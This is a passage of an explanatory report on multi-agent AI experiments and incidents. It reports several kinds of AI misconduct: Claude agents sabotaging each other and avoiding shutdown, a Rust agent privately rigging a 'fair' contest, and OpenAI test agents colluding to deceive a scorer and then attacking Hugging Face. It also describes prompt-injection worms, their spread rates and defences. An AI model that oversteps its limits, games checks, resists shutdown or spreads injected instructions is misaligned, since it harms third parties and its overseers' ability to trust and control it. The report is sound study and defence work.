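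Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. The examples make this believable, but no people did these tasks for comparison. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists failures caused by similarities among agents as a problem it would like to fund research on.

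### Whom to believe

Agents that work together also have to decide how much to rely on each other's reports. In one experiment, an agent called the listener had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two roads to take, in a world it could not observe directly. Four scouts reported to it, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the listener's decisions. The researchers did not warn the listener that any scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict honest reports.

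Suppose traffic moves at 60 km/h on the northern road and 50 km/h on the southern. Two honest scouts report 60 for the northern road, and the liar reports 15. A listener that believes all three averages the reports to 45 and takes the slower southern road. A better policy is to ignore a scout once two others have contradicted it.

Newer models came closer to this better policy. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing roads fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. The scouts were simple scripts that could not argue back or adapt their lies. The better models noticed the liar without being warned. A conventional program could also have excluded it, but only if its developer had anticipated that a scout might lie.

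In a second experiment, the agents had to believe a colleague who contradicted the rest. Psychologists call such a task a *hidden profile*. For example, four agents might have to choose between two chair suppliers. All four have read that supplier A is cheaper and faster, but only one has read that A's chairs failed a fire test. B is the better choice, but the group will probably miss this unless that agent mentions the test and the others take it seriously.

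Anthropic ran 400 such discussions per model, about hiring, investments and buying property. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. A group succeeded if at least three of its four agents voted for the correct option. Groups on Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of the discussions, and groups on the other models in only 17% to 36%. Four agents voting at random would succeed 31% of the time (5 in 16). For most of the models, groups were therefore roughly as likely to succeed as if they had voted at random, even though their members together had all the necessary facts.

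Human groups also fail when someone does not mention a fact only they know, or mentions it but gives up once the others agree on something else. The published results do not separate these causes, but the agents' messages should. If the fire test never appears in them, the agent that knew about it did not share it. If it appears and the group still votes for A, the others ignored it or gave it too little weight.

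Anthropic points out that the two experiments require opposite corrections. More suspicion would protect the listener from the lying scout, but it would also make the group less likely to believe the one agent that has read about the fire test. Institutions help people decide whom to trust. A supplier with a bad record loses customers, and a court can discount a witness who has something to gain. Agents that have never met and will not remember each other have no such record. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

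### Three agents and one program

In the experiment that attracted the most attention, three agents running the same model worked on a Python program that ran on a fourth machine. The researchers told one agent to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic carried out 120 runs per model.

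The agents were soon undoing each other's work. With every model tested, they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* calls the agents paranoid, which is only half right because other agents really were undoing their work, though not to obstruct them. Each had a legitimate order from its user, and none had been told that the orders clashed.

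After this misreading, the agents began sabotaging each other. They protected their own versions, repeatedly and automatically shut down the others' programs, locked each other out of the machine and disguised their code as someone else's. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware. The agents' reasoning shows that they sometimes recognized the possible harm. An agent on Mythos Preview considered removing the others' access and called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

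The researchers sorted the runs by how they ended:

| Outcome | What it means | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to go on | Some runs |
| Truce | All agents agree on a resolution | 98% of runs with Mythos 5 |
| Not settled | The fight is still going on after four hours | Dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |

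Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours. The 98% for Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs, reflects only how the runs ended. It includes some in which one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace, so it doesn't mean that 98% of the runs were free of sabotage. Anthropic warns that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordination and can resort to force sooner.

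The agents could reach truces once they recognised that the others were also following orders. They had no forum this time, so they left messages in text files and in the notes that accompany changes to code. In many of these runs, they apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the clash and asked for a person to decide. One agent on Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

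In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest, agreeing to measure how well the program performed in each language and keep the winner. The Rust agent proposed this as a fair and verifiable test, but its private reasoning shows that it expected Rust to win and didn't want to be seen choosing measures that favored it. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' orders. Someone who read only the agents' messages would probably have thought the contest was fair.

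*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that this truce did not give two of the three users what they had asked for. Any outcome would have disappointed at least two of them, since the program could move to only one language. The stronger complaint is that the agents made the choice themselves. But when a truce ended with the agents asking a person to decide, the choice stayed with people who had the authority to make it.

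### Conflicts without motives

Programmers usually define a conflict between two tasks without any reference to intentions. Lecture slides from UT Austin on running agents in parallel give such a definition. Write R for the set of files that a task reads and W for the set that it writes. Tasks A and B conflict if

```
W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B)   or   W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A)
```

contains at least one file. In words, one task changes something that the other reads or changes. All three agents had orders to replace the same program, so this test would have flagged the clash before any of them started. The slides also warn that tasks can depend on a shared assumption even when their files differ, so the test doesn't catch everything.

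When a conventional program finds that another has locked a file, it typically waits or stops with an error message. Git marks the lines where two versions conflict and leaves the choice to whoever is merging them. Neither program has a step for judging whether the other side meant harm.

Conventional programs could still have conflicted over the backend in a limited way. If three firms each wrote a program that reinstalled its own version whenever that version disappeared, the programs would overwrite one another indefinitely, much as the two booksellers' programs kept raising their prices. But they would not lock accounts or disguise themselves unless a developer had written code for it, and they would not agree to stop. In Anthropic's runs, both the sabotage and the truces depended on what the agents concluded about each other's intentions.

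### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

The researchers deliberately assigned contradictory tasks, and the agents had full administrator rights, which let them lock accounts. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use, so the 98% figure can't be used to estimate what happens in deployed systems. This seems right, since the experiment shows how Claude agents behave once such a conflict has begun but doesn't measure how often one begins.

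Ordinary precautions would also have prevented much of the damage. An agent without administrator rights can't lock another agent's account. A reservation file like the one in Carlini's project would have shown the second and third agents that the job was already taken, although an agent with full rights could have deleted the file.

But the set-up does not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic says that something it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but gives no details. Mythos 5 agents had also fought while solving mathematics problems, when a fault sometimes started them in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. In its June system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in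 pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic later found similar recklessness when it investigated real security incidents.

A more serious limitation is that the experiments used only Claude. Three copies of a model are likely to misread the situation in the same way, and each one's countermeasures then seem to confirm the others' suspicions. Copies might also find it easier to agree on a truce, since a proposal that seems reasonable to one will probably seem reasonable to the rest. The researchers do not report any runs with mixed models, so it isn't clear which effect is stronger. Agents from other companies can also exceed their orders as a group, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but that attack doesn't show how they would handle this conflict.

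Even among Anthropic's own models, results from one were a poor guide to another. Across models, success in the hidden-profile discussions ranged from 17% to 85%, and the most common ending of the conflict changed from force or stalemate to a truce. A firm that replaces its model might therefore find that its agents behave quite differently together, for better or worse, even if its instructions stay the same.

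The agents' instructions may matter just as much. The researchers do not report trying the simplest remedy, which is to add a sentence to each prompt saying that other agents might have different orders for the same program. This might have prevented many of these fights, since a similarly small change in wording affected prices in the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues.

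## Instructions that pass from one agent to another: the Agents of Chaos study

Anthropic's feuding agents each followed an order from their own user. An agent can also follow a stranger's orders, because its model receives messages and instructions in the same text. If a message also gets the agent to forward it, it can reach many agents whose owners have never heard of the sender.

### Why databases can keep data apart from commands

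Conventional programs have had a similar problem with SQL, the language in which they send commands to a database. Suppose a furniture supplier's website looks up orders by the customer's name, and a careless programmer simply pastes whatever the customer types into the command. For a customer called O'Brien, the website then sends this:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'O'Brien'
```

In SQL, apostrophes mark where a piece of data begins and ends. The database therefore takes "O" as the name and treats the rest as part of the command. Here this only causes an error, but an attacker can choose the text so that the leftover part is a working command, such as one that deletes orders. Programmers call this *SQL injection*.

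The remedy is a *parameterised query*, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the value separately:

```
command:  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
value:    O'Brien
```

The command is now complete without the value, so the database treats anything the customer types as a name to search for.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent remedy. The NCSC published the article in December 2025. In one example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter regards the CV as data, but the model just predicts the next token from all the text before it. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to give their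 own instructions priority. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but they don't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the CV.

David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special rights on the outsider's behalf. Developers should assume that the model will sometimes be tricked and limit the damage it can do. If they can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

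This is a judgement about how today's models work, and David C writes only that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. The argument also applies only to the model, not to the conventional code around it, so a supplier's order tool can still refuse every order above 100 chairs, whatever the model has read.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents, often trying to mislead them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the personal-assistant program also common on Moltbook. Each had its own virtual machine, a memory that lasted between conversations, and accounts for e-mail and Discord, a group-chat service. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit all their own files, including their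 standing instructions.

The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared one Discord server and ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira shared another server and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner with authority over it, and researchers other than the owner ran most of the tests.

The agents were less independent than this set-up suggests. They could start work on their own every 30 minutes or at fixed times, but this scheduling often failed, and people prompted most of what the agents did. The study therefore shows more about what people can get such agents to do than about what the agents do when left alone.

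### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents were to behave in particular ways. When reminded to check what day it was, Ash followed the new rules. It sent Flux a manipulative e-mail intended to make Flux shut down, and it removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

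Ash then sent Jarvis the link and explained what the constitution was for, although nobody had asked it to. In Shapira and colleagues' view, this extended the attacker's control to a second agent. But they do not report that Jarvis followed any of the rules, so the episode shows only that an agent can pass on harmful instructions in a harmless-looking document.

A conventional program that loads its settings from a file a stranger can edit has a similar weakness, but a developer made that mistake and another developer can find it in the code. Ash acquired its weakness in a friendly conversation after its owner had set it up.

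### Conversations without an end

Early in the study, two agents kept replying to each other until their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, down. A person had been prompting them every few messages, so there had been no real loop. The researchers then tried to create one by telling Ash and Flux to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days.

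The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, or about 6,700 a day. That is far less than Anthropic's bug-hunting agents generated, but the conversation had no planned end, and the owners were paying for something a stranger had started. The agents also gave themselves new work. They designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

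Two programs that send automatic e-mail replies can also answer each other forever. Mail programs can prevent this by labelling automatic replies and not answering messages with that label. Ash and Flux wrote something new each time, so a program would have had trouble recognising the loop from the text. A cap on the number of messages would still have stopped it.

In another attempt, Flux mistook its own earlier posts for messages from a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare the two. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did not intervene. Flux recognized it after about six minutes.

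### Warnings, true and false

The agents also helped each other. After Doug learned to download research papers, a researcher asked it to teach Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its request. Mira reported what had gone wrong, and Doug suggested another address, which worked.

Some agents recognised attempts to misuse them. When a researcher tried to get one to publish a fake system announcement containing hidden instructions for other agents, it decoded the instructions and refused. Another researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Their owner later reminded both to check their e-mail, and they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug warned her that the researcher was using the same tactic on both of them, and Mira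 agreed to stop complying with such requests. This coordination was emergent because nobody had told the agents to compare their experiences or agree on a policy, but it was modest because their owner had provided the channel and the reminder.

Doug's warning worked because Mira changed its behaviour after reading a message from another agent. Harmful instructions spread the same way, and an agent that heeds warnings can be misled by a false one. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner asked the agent to spread an alarming, invented accusation against a named person. Ash e-mailed its contacts, and within minutes several were asking about the message.

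Agents can also add to a false accusation. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports tests on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. The testers manipulated one agent into posting that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Some agents invented supporting details, and a comment calling the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

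Even a correct shared conclusion can rest on weak evidence. A researcher e-mailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly rejected the claim. But they checked it by messaging the owner's Discord account, and a thief in control of that account would have given the same answer. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation, though both had relied on the same account and ran on the same model.

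### What cases without rates can support

Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out whether certain failures could happen at all, not how often agents fail. One documented example is enough to show that a failure is possible. Their study shows that an agent with these tools can adopt a stranger's rules and send them to another agent, but not that this is common.

Even a rare failure is likely to turn up when many people look for it. If an attack works 5% of the time and twenty researchers each try it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. The researchers did not record every failed attempt, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

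The refusals are just as hard to interpret. One agent resisted more than 14 variations of an attack that used fake administrator commands, but an agent that gives in one time in ten would still resist all of 14 independent attempts about 23% of the time (0.9¹⁴).

The study also can't rank the two models. Ash, on Kimi K2.5, appears in most of the worst episodes, while Doug and Mira, on Claude, appear in several of the encouraging ones. But the agents had different owners and visitors, and Doug and Mira also carried out most of the commands that strangers gave them.

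### When a text spreads

Suppose each agent that acts on a harmful message forwards it to 10 others. If 5% of the recipients act on it, each affected agent leads to an average of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 new ones. Starting from 100 affected agents, the next three rounds add about 50, 25 and 12 more, and the spread dies out. If 20% act on it, each affected agent leads to an average of 10 × 0.20 = 2 new ones. Starting from one agent, the next three rounds add 2, 4 and 8 more, and the tenth adds 1,024.

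An outbreak can keep growing only if each agent that complies leads, on average, to more than one other agent complying. With 10 recipients per message, that requires a success rate above 10%, so a fairly small change in how often agents comply can determine whether the message dies out or spreads widely. Chance also matters at the start, since even at a 20% success rate, a message that begins with a single agent dies out about 16% of the time. The calculation assumes that every recipient is new and equally likely to comply. In a real group, the message would increasingly reach agents that had already seen it.

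Researchers first built self-copying prompts in 2024. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), an attack called Morris II showed that such prompts could spread between applications built on language models, and another, Prompt Infection, showed that they could spread through direct messages between models. Morris II is named after the worm of 1988, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits the term "prompt infection" to Lee and Tiwari and compares such infections to viruses that change as they spread, since an agent can reword the instructions it passes on. A third attack, Agent Smith, used a picture instead of text.

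A conventional worm exploits a particular flaw in each computer it infects, and a software update that fixes the flaw keeps that worm out. A harmful message to an agent uses the agent's ordinary ability to read requests and write to others, and the same agent may refuse the message once and comply the next time.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened with OpenClaw agents on a private test network. They counted a trial as a success only if the target saved the harmful instructions, carried them out and passed them on. Of 2,250 trials with five models, 63% succeeded. They assumed that each agent has five contacts, so a success rate above 20% is enough for the number of affected agents to grow.

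| Model | Success on first attempt | New cases at five contacts | Success within three attempts | New cases at five contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 3.1 | 84% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 2.7 | 78% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 2.4 | 56% | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 2.3 | 56% | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 1.1 | 40% | 2.0 |

Kimi K2.5, Ash's model, was barely above the dividing line after one attempt and clearly above it after three. A test that allows the attacker only one attempt can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

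Zhang and colleagues then projected that, among 40,000 agents, between 37% and 58% would remain affected even if owners repaired half of the affected agents in every round. This projection depends on the assumed five contacts. On Moltbook, agents answered each other far less often than people do on similar sites. When each agent had to write out the instructions again, the wording became vaguer, and chains averaged 3.0 of a possible five steps.

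### Tests on other recent models

Microsoft Research's agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. In one test, an agent received a message telling it to disclose its user's private data and forward the request to one other agent. The message passed through all six agents in the group, and each disclosed data. Because every agent forwarded the message to exactly one other, it kept circulating without multiplying. It circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, stopping only when the agents reached their action limits.

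Microsoft also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace, while smaller models were quite vulnerable. It contrasts this with GPT-5's difficulties in the network tests, but both the models and the attacks differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the network itself contributed to those difficulties.

How far a message spreads also depends on its content. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, gave one of six coding agents a belief and the task of spreading it, and checked what the others had written in their memory files. The belief that AI systems should dominate people spread to agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not to those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Enthusiasm for protecting whales spread much more readily, including among agents on Haiku. When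 the first agent could reach the group only through one intermediary, few of the others adopted the belief.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested whether agents that rarely start something harmful will continue it. In 20 scenarios, they compared normal tasks with tasks that another model had already begun in a forbidden way. Across four set-ups, agents carried out harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of half-finished ones. The rates for half-finished tasks were also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harm directly. These figures probably overstate the risk from an ordinary message, because the researchers presented the forbidden steps as work already in progress, which a model may trust more than a message from another agent.

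These results make it hard to give one success rate for prompt injection between agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, and their results support this for the models that resisted. Zhang and colleagues report far more worrying figures, but their attack was designed for one program and tested on five models, none of them Claude or GPT.

### Defences and what they cost

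Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' standing instructions made the agents almost completely immune in their tests. However, the attackers had not adapted their messages to the warning, and greater suspicion can cause other problems. In *Agents of Chaos*, Doug became suspicious of a researcher who had only asked for a meeting with its owner. It refused the meeting but revealed the owner's private e-mail address in the process.

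David C puts more trust in limiting what an agent can do, and endorses a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more rights than that person. A seller's agent that has just read a buyer's message could then take an order from that buyer, but couldn't look up another customer's prices. The rule also prevents the agent from doing some legitimate jobs, such as using one supplier's message to change a booking with another.

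Isolation works in a similar way by restricting which files and programs an agent can reach. OpenClaw already offers this as an option, and it completely stopped the attack that Zhang and colleagues tested. Yet none of the public installations they examined had the necessary controls switched on. Owners may not know about these controls, or may not want to give up the access that makes such an assistant useful.

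Agents can also be less isolated than they appear. Wu and colleagues showed that a common testing program placed agents in separate containers (walled-off software environments) but left them on the same network, so text could pass between them. Disconnecting the receiving agent from the network blocked this without affecting its local work, but would also remove web access from any agent that needs it.

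Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. A model with no tools could read the buyer's message and fill in a form with an item, a quantity and a date. Conventional code would check the form and pass only the form to the agent that can place orders. A malicious message could still produce a wrong quantity, but it couldn't pass on a request for a customer list because the form has no field for one. This requires an extra model call and gives up some of the benefits of free text. The form has no place for "if possible", for example, so the agent might reject an order for 40 chairs when the buyer would have accepted 32.

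Developers can also require a person's approval before an agent pays, deletes or sends anything important. Suppose a firm's agent handles 200 orders a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking every order would take 100 minutes a day. The firm could cut that to five minutes by checking only the ten largest orders, but the other 190 would go unchecked.

The approval must also come from the right person. When a researcher asked Ash to delete an e-mail containing a secret, Ash proposed resetting its whole e-mail set-up and twice asked the researcher, instead of its owner, to confirm. In another test, Ash recognised an impostor in a shared channel by checking the account's permanent number, then accepted the same person in a new private channel because the display name matched its owner's. Conventional code could check the number every time, so the check wouldn't depend on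 the model's decision.

Wu and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, which found that some defences that slowed the spread of malicious instructions also impaired collaboration between agents. David C gives no figures for how much usefulness an agent loses when its permissions are restricted, and the loss would vary a great deal with the job. An agent that only answers questions about chairs loses little if it can't run commands, but Ash could hardly have set up its e-mail without them.

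Once a harmful instruction has spread, stopping the sender isn't enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that every copy needs its own repair, and that copies may be in other agents' memories or in shared files. Zhang and colleagues restarted affected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and no agent removed the instructions by itself. Somebody has to find out which agents received the text, and a search for the original wording may miss copies that an agent reworded before passing them on.

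## OpenAI's test agents and their message board, July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's test agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had asked them to. They coordinated the attack on a message board they had made themselves. In the prompt-injection studies, by contrast, people usually wrote the harmful instructions and agents passed them on.

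*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as their investigation, in August. Its report also covers the months before the attack.

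### An isolated test with a shared repository

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the agent succeeded. The instructions prohibited any other way of getting the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with enough tokens to work for days. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

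Many of the tasks had no solution because the flaw could not lead to the flag. ExploitGym's developers did not intend this and estimate that it affects 30–40% of the programs. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model.

OpenAI intended each agent to work without access to the internet or to other agents. But all the agents fetched software packages from the same internal repository, where each agent could see traces of what others had fetched and leave something for them to find.

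Agents had already done this in training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the repository asking anyone who found the file to upload it. The next day, other agents discovered such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as using "unauthorized channels", but they could write these notes with the login OpenAI had given them for installing packages.

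Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for instance, a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the repository as a message board, but the staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents used the repository so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI replaced it two days later, which erased the old messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet recognise how significant the messages were.

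### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, concluded that the task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same repository and that it could create folders there, so it created one whose name was a request for ideas. Some agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it, and its own board soon became much more popular.

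Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One newcomer's chain of thought reads "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". PHASEONE10841 thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. It apparently did not realise that its own request had prompted them.

That first request gave so little context that a human might not have understood it, but other agents answered at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared the missing context because they ran on the same or similar models and worked on similar tasks. The same kind of resemblance had been a nuisance when Anthropic's agents gave their working copies identical names, but here it helped agents that didn't know each other to communicate.

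Of the 63,363 messages that the researchers could classify by purpose, 59% shared information or ideas, 30% asked for something and 11% reported a result. About 25,000 messages were addressed to particular recipients.

### Names, mailboxes and vetoes

A typical request had roughly this form, shown here with invented names and harmless content:

```
zzASK_ANNA17_TO_BORIS42_OS1608_CAN_YOU_SHARE_YOUR_NOTES_REPLY_zzANSWER_ANNA17
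```

The letters "zz" kept messages at the top of the list, because the agents' usual tool sorted the repository's entries in reverse alphabetical order. The letters were followed by the message type, the sender, the recipient, what appears to be the time, the question, and a label for the answer. FIPA's message language from the 1990s had nearly the same parts, including a message type, called a performative, such as "request", and a `:reply-with` field. But nobody had defined what "ASK" or "OFFER" committed an agent to, and no software checked that the agents' messages followed the format.

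Over four days, the agents added further conventions:

| Convention | What it was for | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Self-chosen names | Letting agents address and credit each other | A name usually belonged to one agent, with occasional mix-ups |
| Mailboxes | Collecting one agent's messages in a folder, because the main list had become too long | Nobody used the first one; later ones caught on |
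| HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" | Keeping agents from changing shared files or systems at the same time | Many agents complied, but others ignored a HOLD or allowed too little time for a VETO |
| Signed messages | Proving who had sent a message, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name | At least 19 agents published keys, but one acted on a signature without checking it |

The mailboxes show how a convention could spread. An agent created the first one on 9 July and announced it, but no one ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently independently, had the same idea and asked others to use its mailbox. It then tried to write to a third agent's mailbox, which didn't exist yet. The third agent adopted the practice about five hours after that, and more agents followed. One of them looked into an existing mailbox, noted in its reasoning that this was a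 new convention and set up its own mailbox, which eventually received 124 entries. On Moltbook, researchers could not tell such copying from coincidence, because they saw only the posts.

The HOLD and VETO signals worked best when agents treated them as part of a shared procedure. In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a particular shared file. The file disappeared and B did not answer. Agent D had a copy but was reluctant to break the rule, so it looked up how agent C had handled a similar gap. D announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. B thanked D when it returned.

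Other agents were less careful. One proposed a riskier step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, so it received none. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, and suspected a reckless or malicious colleague. Anthropic's feuding agents had jumped to a similar conclusion, but this agent planned to restore its version and post a VETO. The board gave it a way to object that Anthropic's agents lacked at first.

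No developer specified these conventions, so this is emergent coordination on a much larger scale than in the earlier cases. But the agents probably didn't invent every idea, because vetoes, owners and signed messages are common in human organisations and software projects, which the models' training data describe at length.

### A coordinator without authority

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841's first message, a second agent with the same task found the board. It took a similar name, said it had a much larger budget left and asked for notes. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. Agents with the same task often formed teams this way and called each other "exact duplicates".

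The second PHASEONE agent became an important coordinator. It divided the work into projects, appointed agents to lead them and sent hundreds of assignments, though it had no way to enforce them. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% on 11 July. Recipients often passed parts of the work to others, so its influence extended beyond the assignments it sent itself. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

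The main projects aimed to make the scorer pass tasks that the agents hadn't solved. Within hours of the first message, agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. But they inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also examine their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags, so they tried to deceive it about how they had got them.

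As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. The agents could have received full marks by simply submitting their flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. Sharing information did not correct the mistake, presumably because they all relied on the same paper, and newcomers learned of the check from agents that already believed in it.

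### Agents that gave up their own tasks

An agent that had seen its flag too early called itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to detect this and disqualify it. Such agents were therefore good candidates to volunteer for experiments that could ruin their own tasks.

Some of these experiments would have been useless to an agent working alone. OpenAI's system shut an agent down after it submitted its answer, so the agent could not observe how the scorer worked. Through the board, an agent could arrange for information to reach the others after it had stopped. The second PHASEONE agent appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to take part.

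The cases vary a good deal:

- On 9 July, an agent called 53927 agreed to run a test that might crash its own run. It promised to report back, but its transcript ends just after the test. Other agents then warned everyone against repeating it.
- KAM1196A promised to run a dangerous experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds. Its reasoning suggests that it gave in, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm this.
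- An agent with a large budget hesitated to end its run early. After others pressed it, it concluded, "Sacrifice rational."
- The agent that first proposed leaving signals behind for the others deleted its own shortly before submitting. It had calculated that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

These seemingly very generous choices didn't require much concern for others. If a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and giving up that chance to run an experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, the group gains an expected 300 × 0.01 = 3 passes while the agent loses 0.02 of a pass. It would volunteer even if it valued another agent's pass at a hundredth of its own. KAM1196A wrote down a rough version of this comparison, weighing the value to many against its own reduced prospects.

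The comparison was sound only if the belief behind it was true. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the scorer, poisoned agents had lost nothing, and some may have destroyed tasks they could have passed.

### How about 700 agents joined the attack

By this time the agents had left their test environment and reached the internet. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent obtained data from one of Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the result and shared it. A third abandoned another project and set up a place on the board to organise the work.

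The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. In the afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the attack's main coordinators, assigning other agents to separate "lanes". OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

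Accounts of the agents' motive differ. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues think most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or records of earlier runs, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help peers. It judged that the main motive was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap because a record of an earlier run might reveal both a solution and how the scorer worked.

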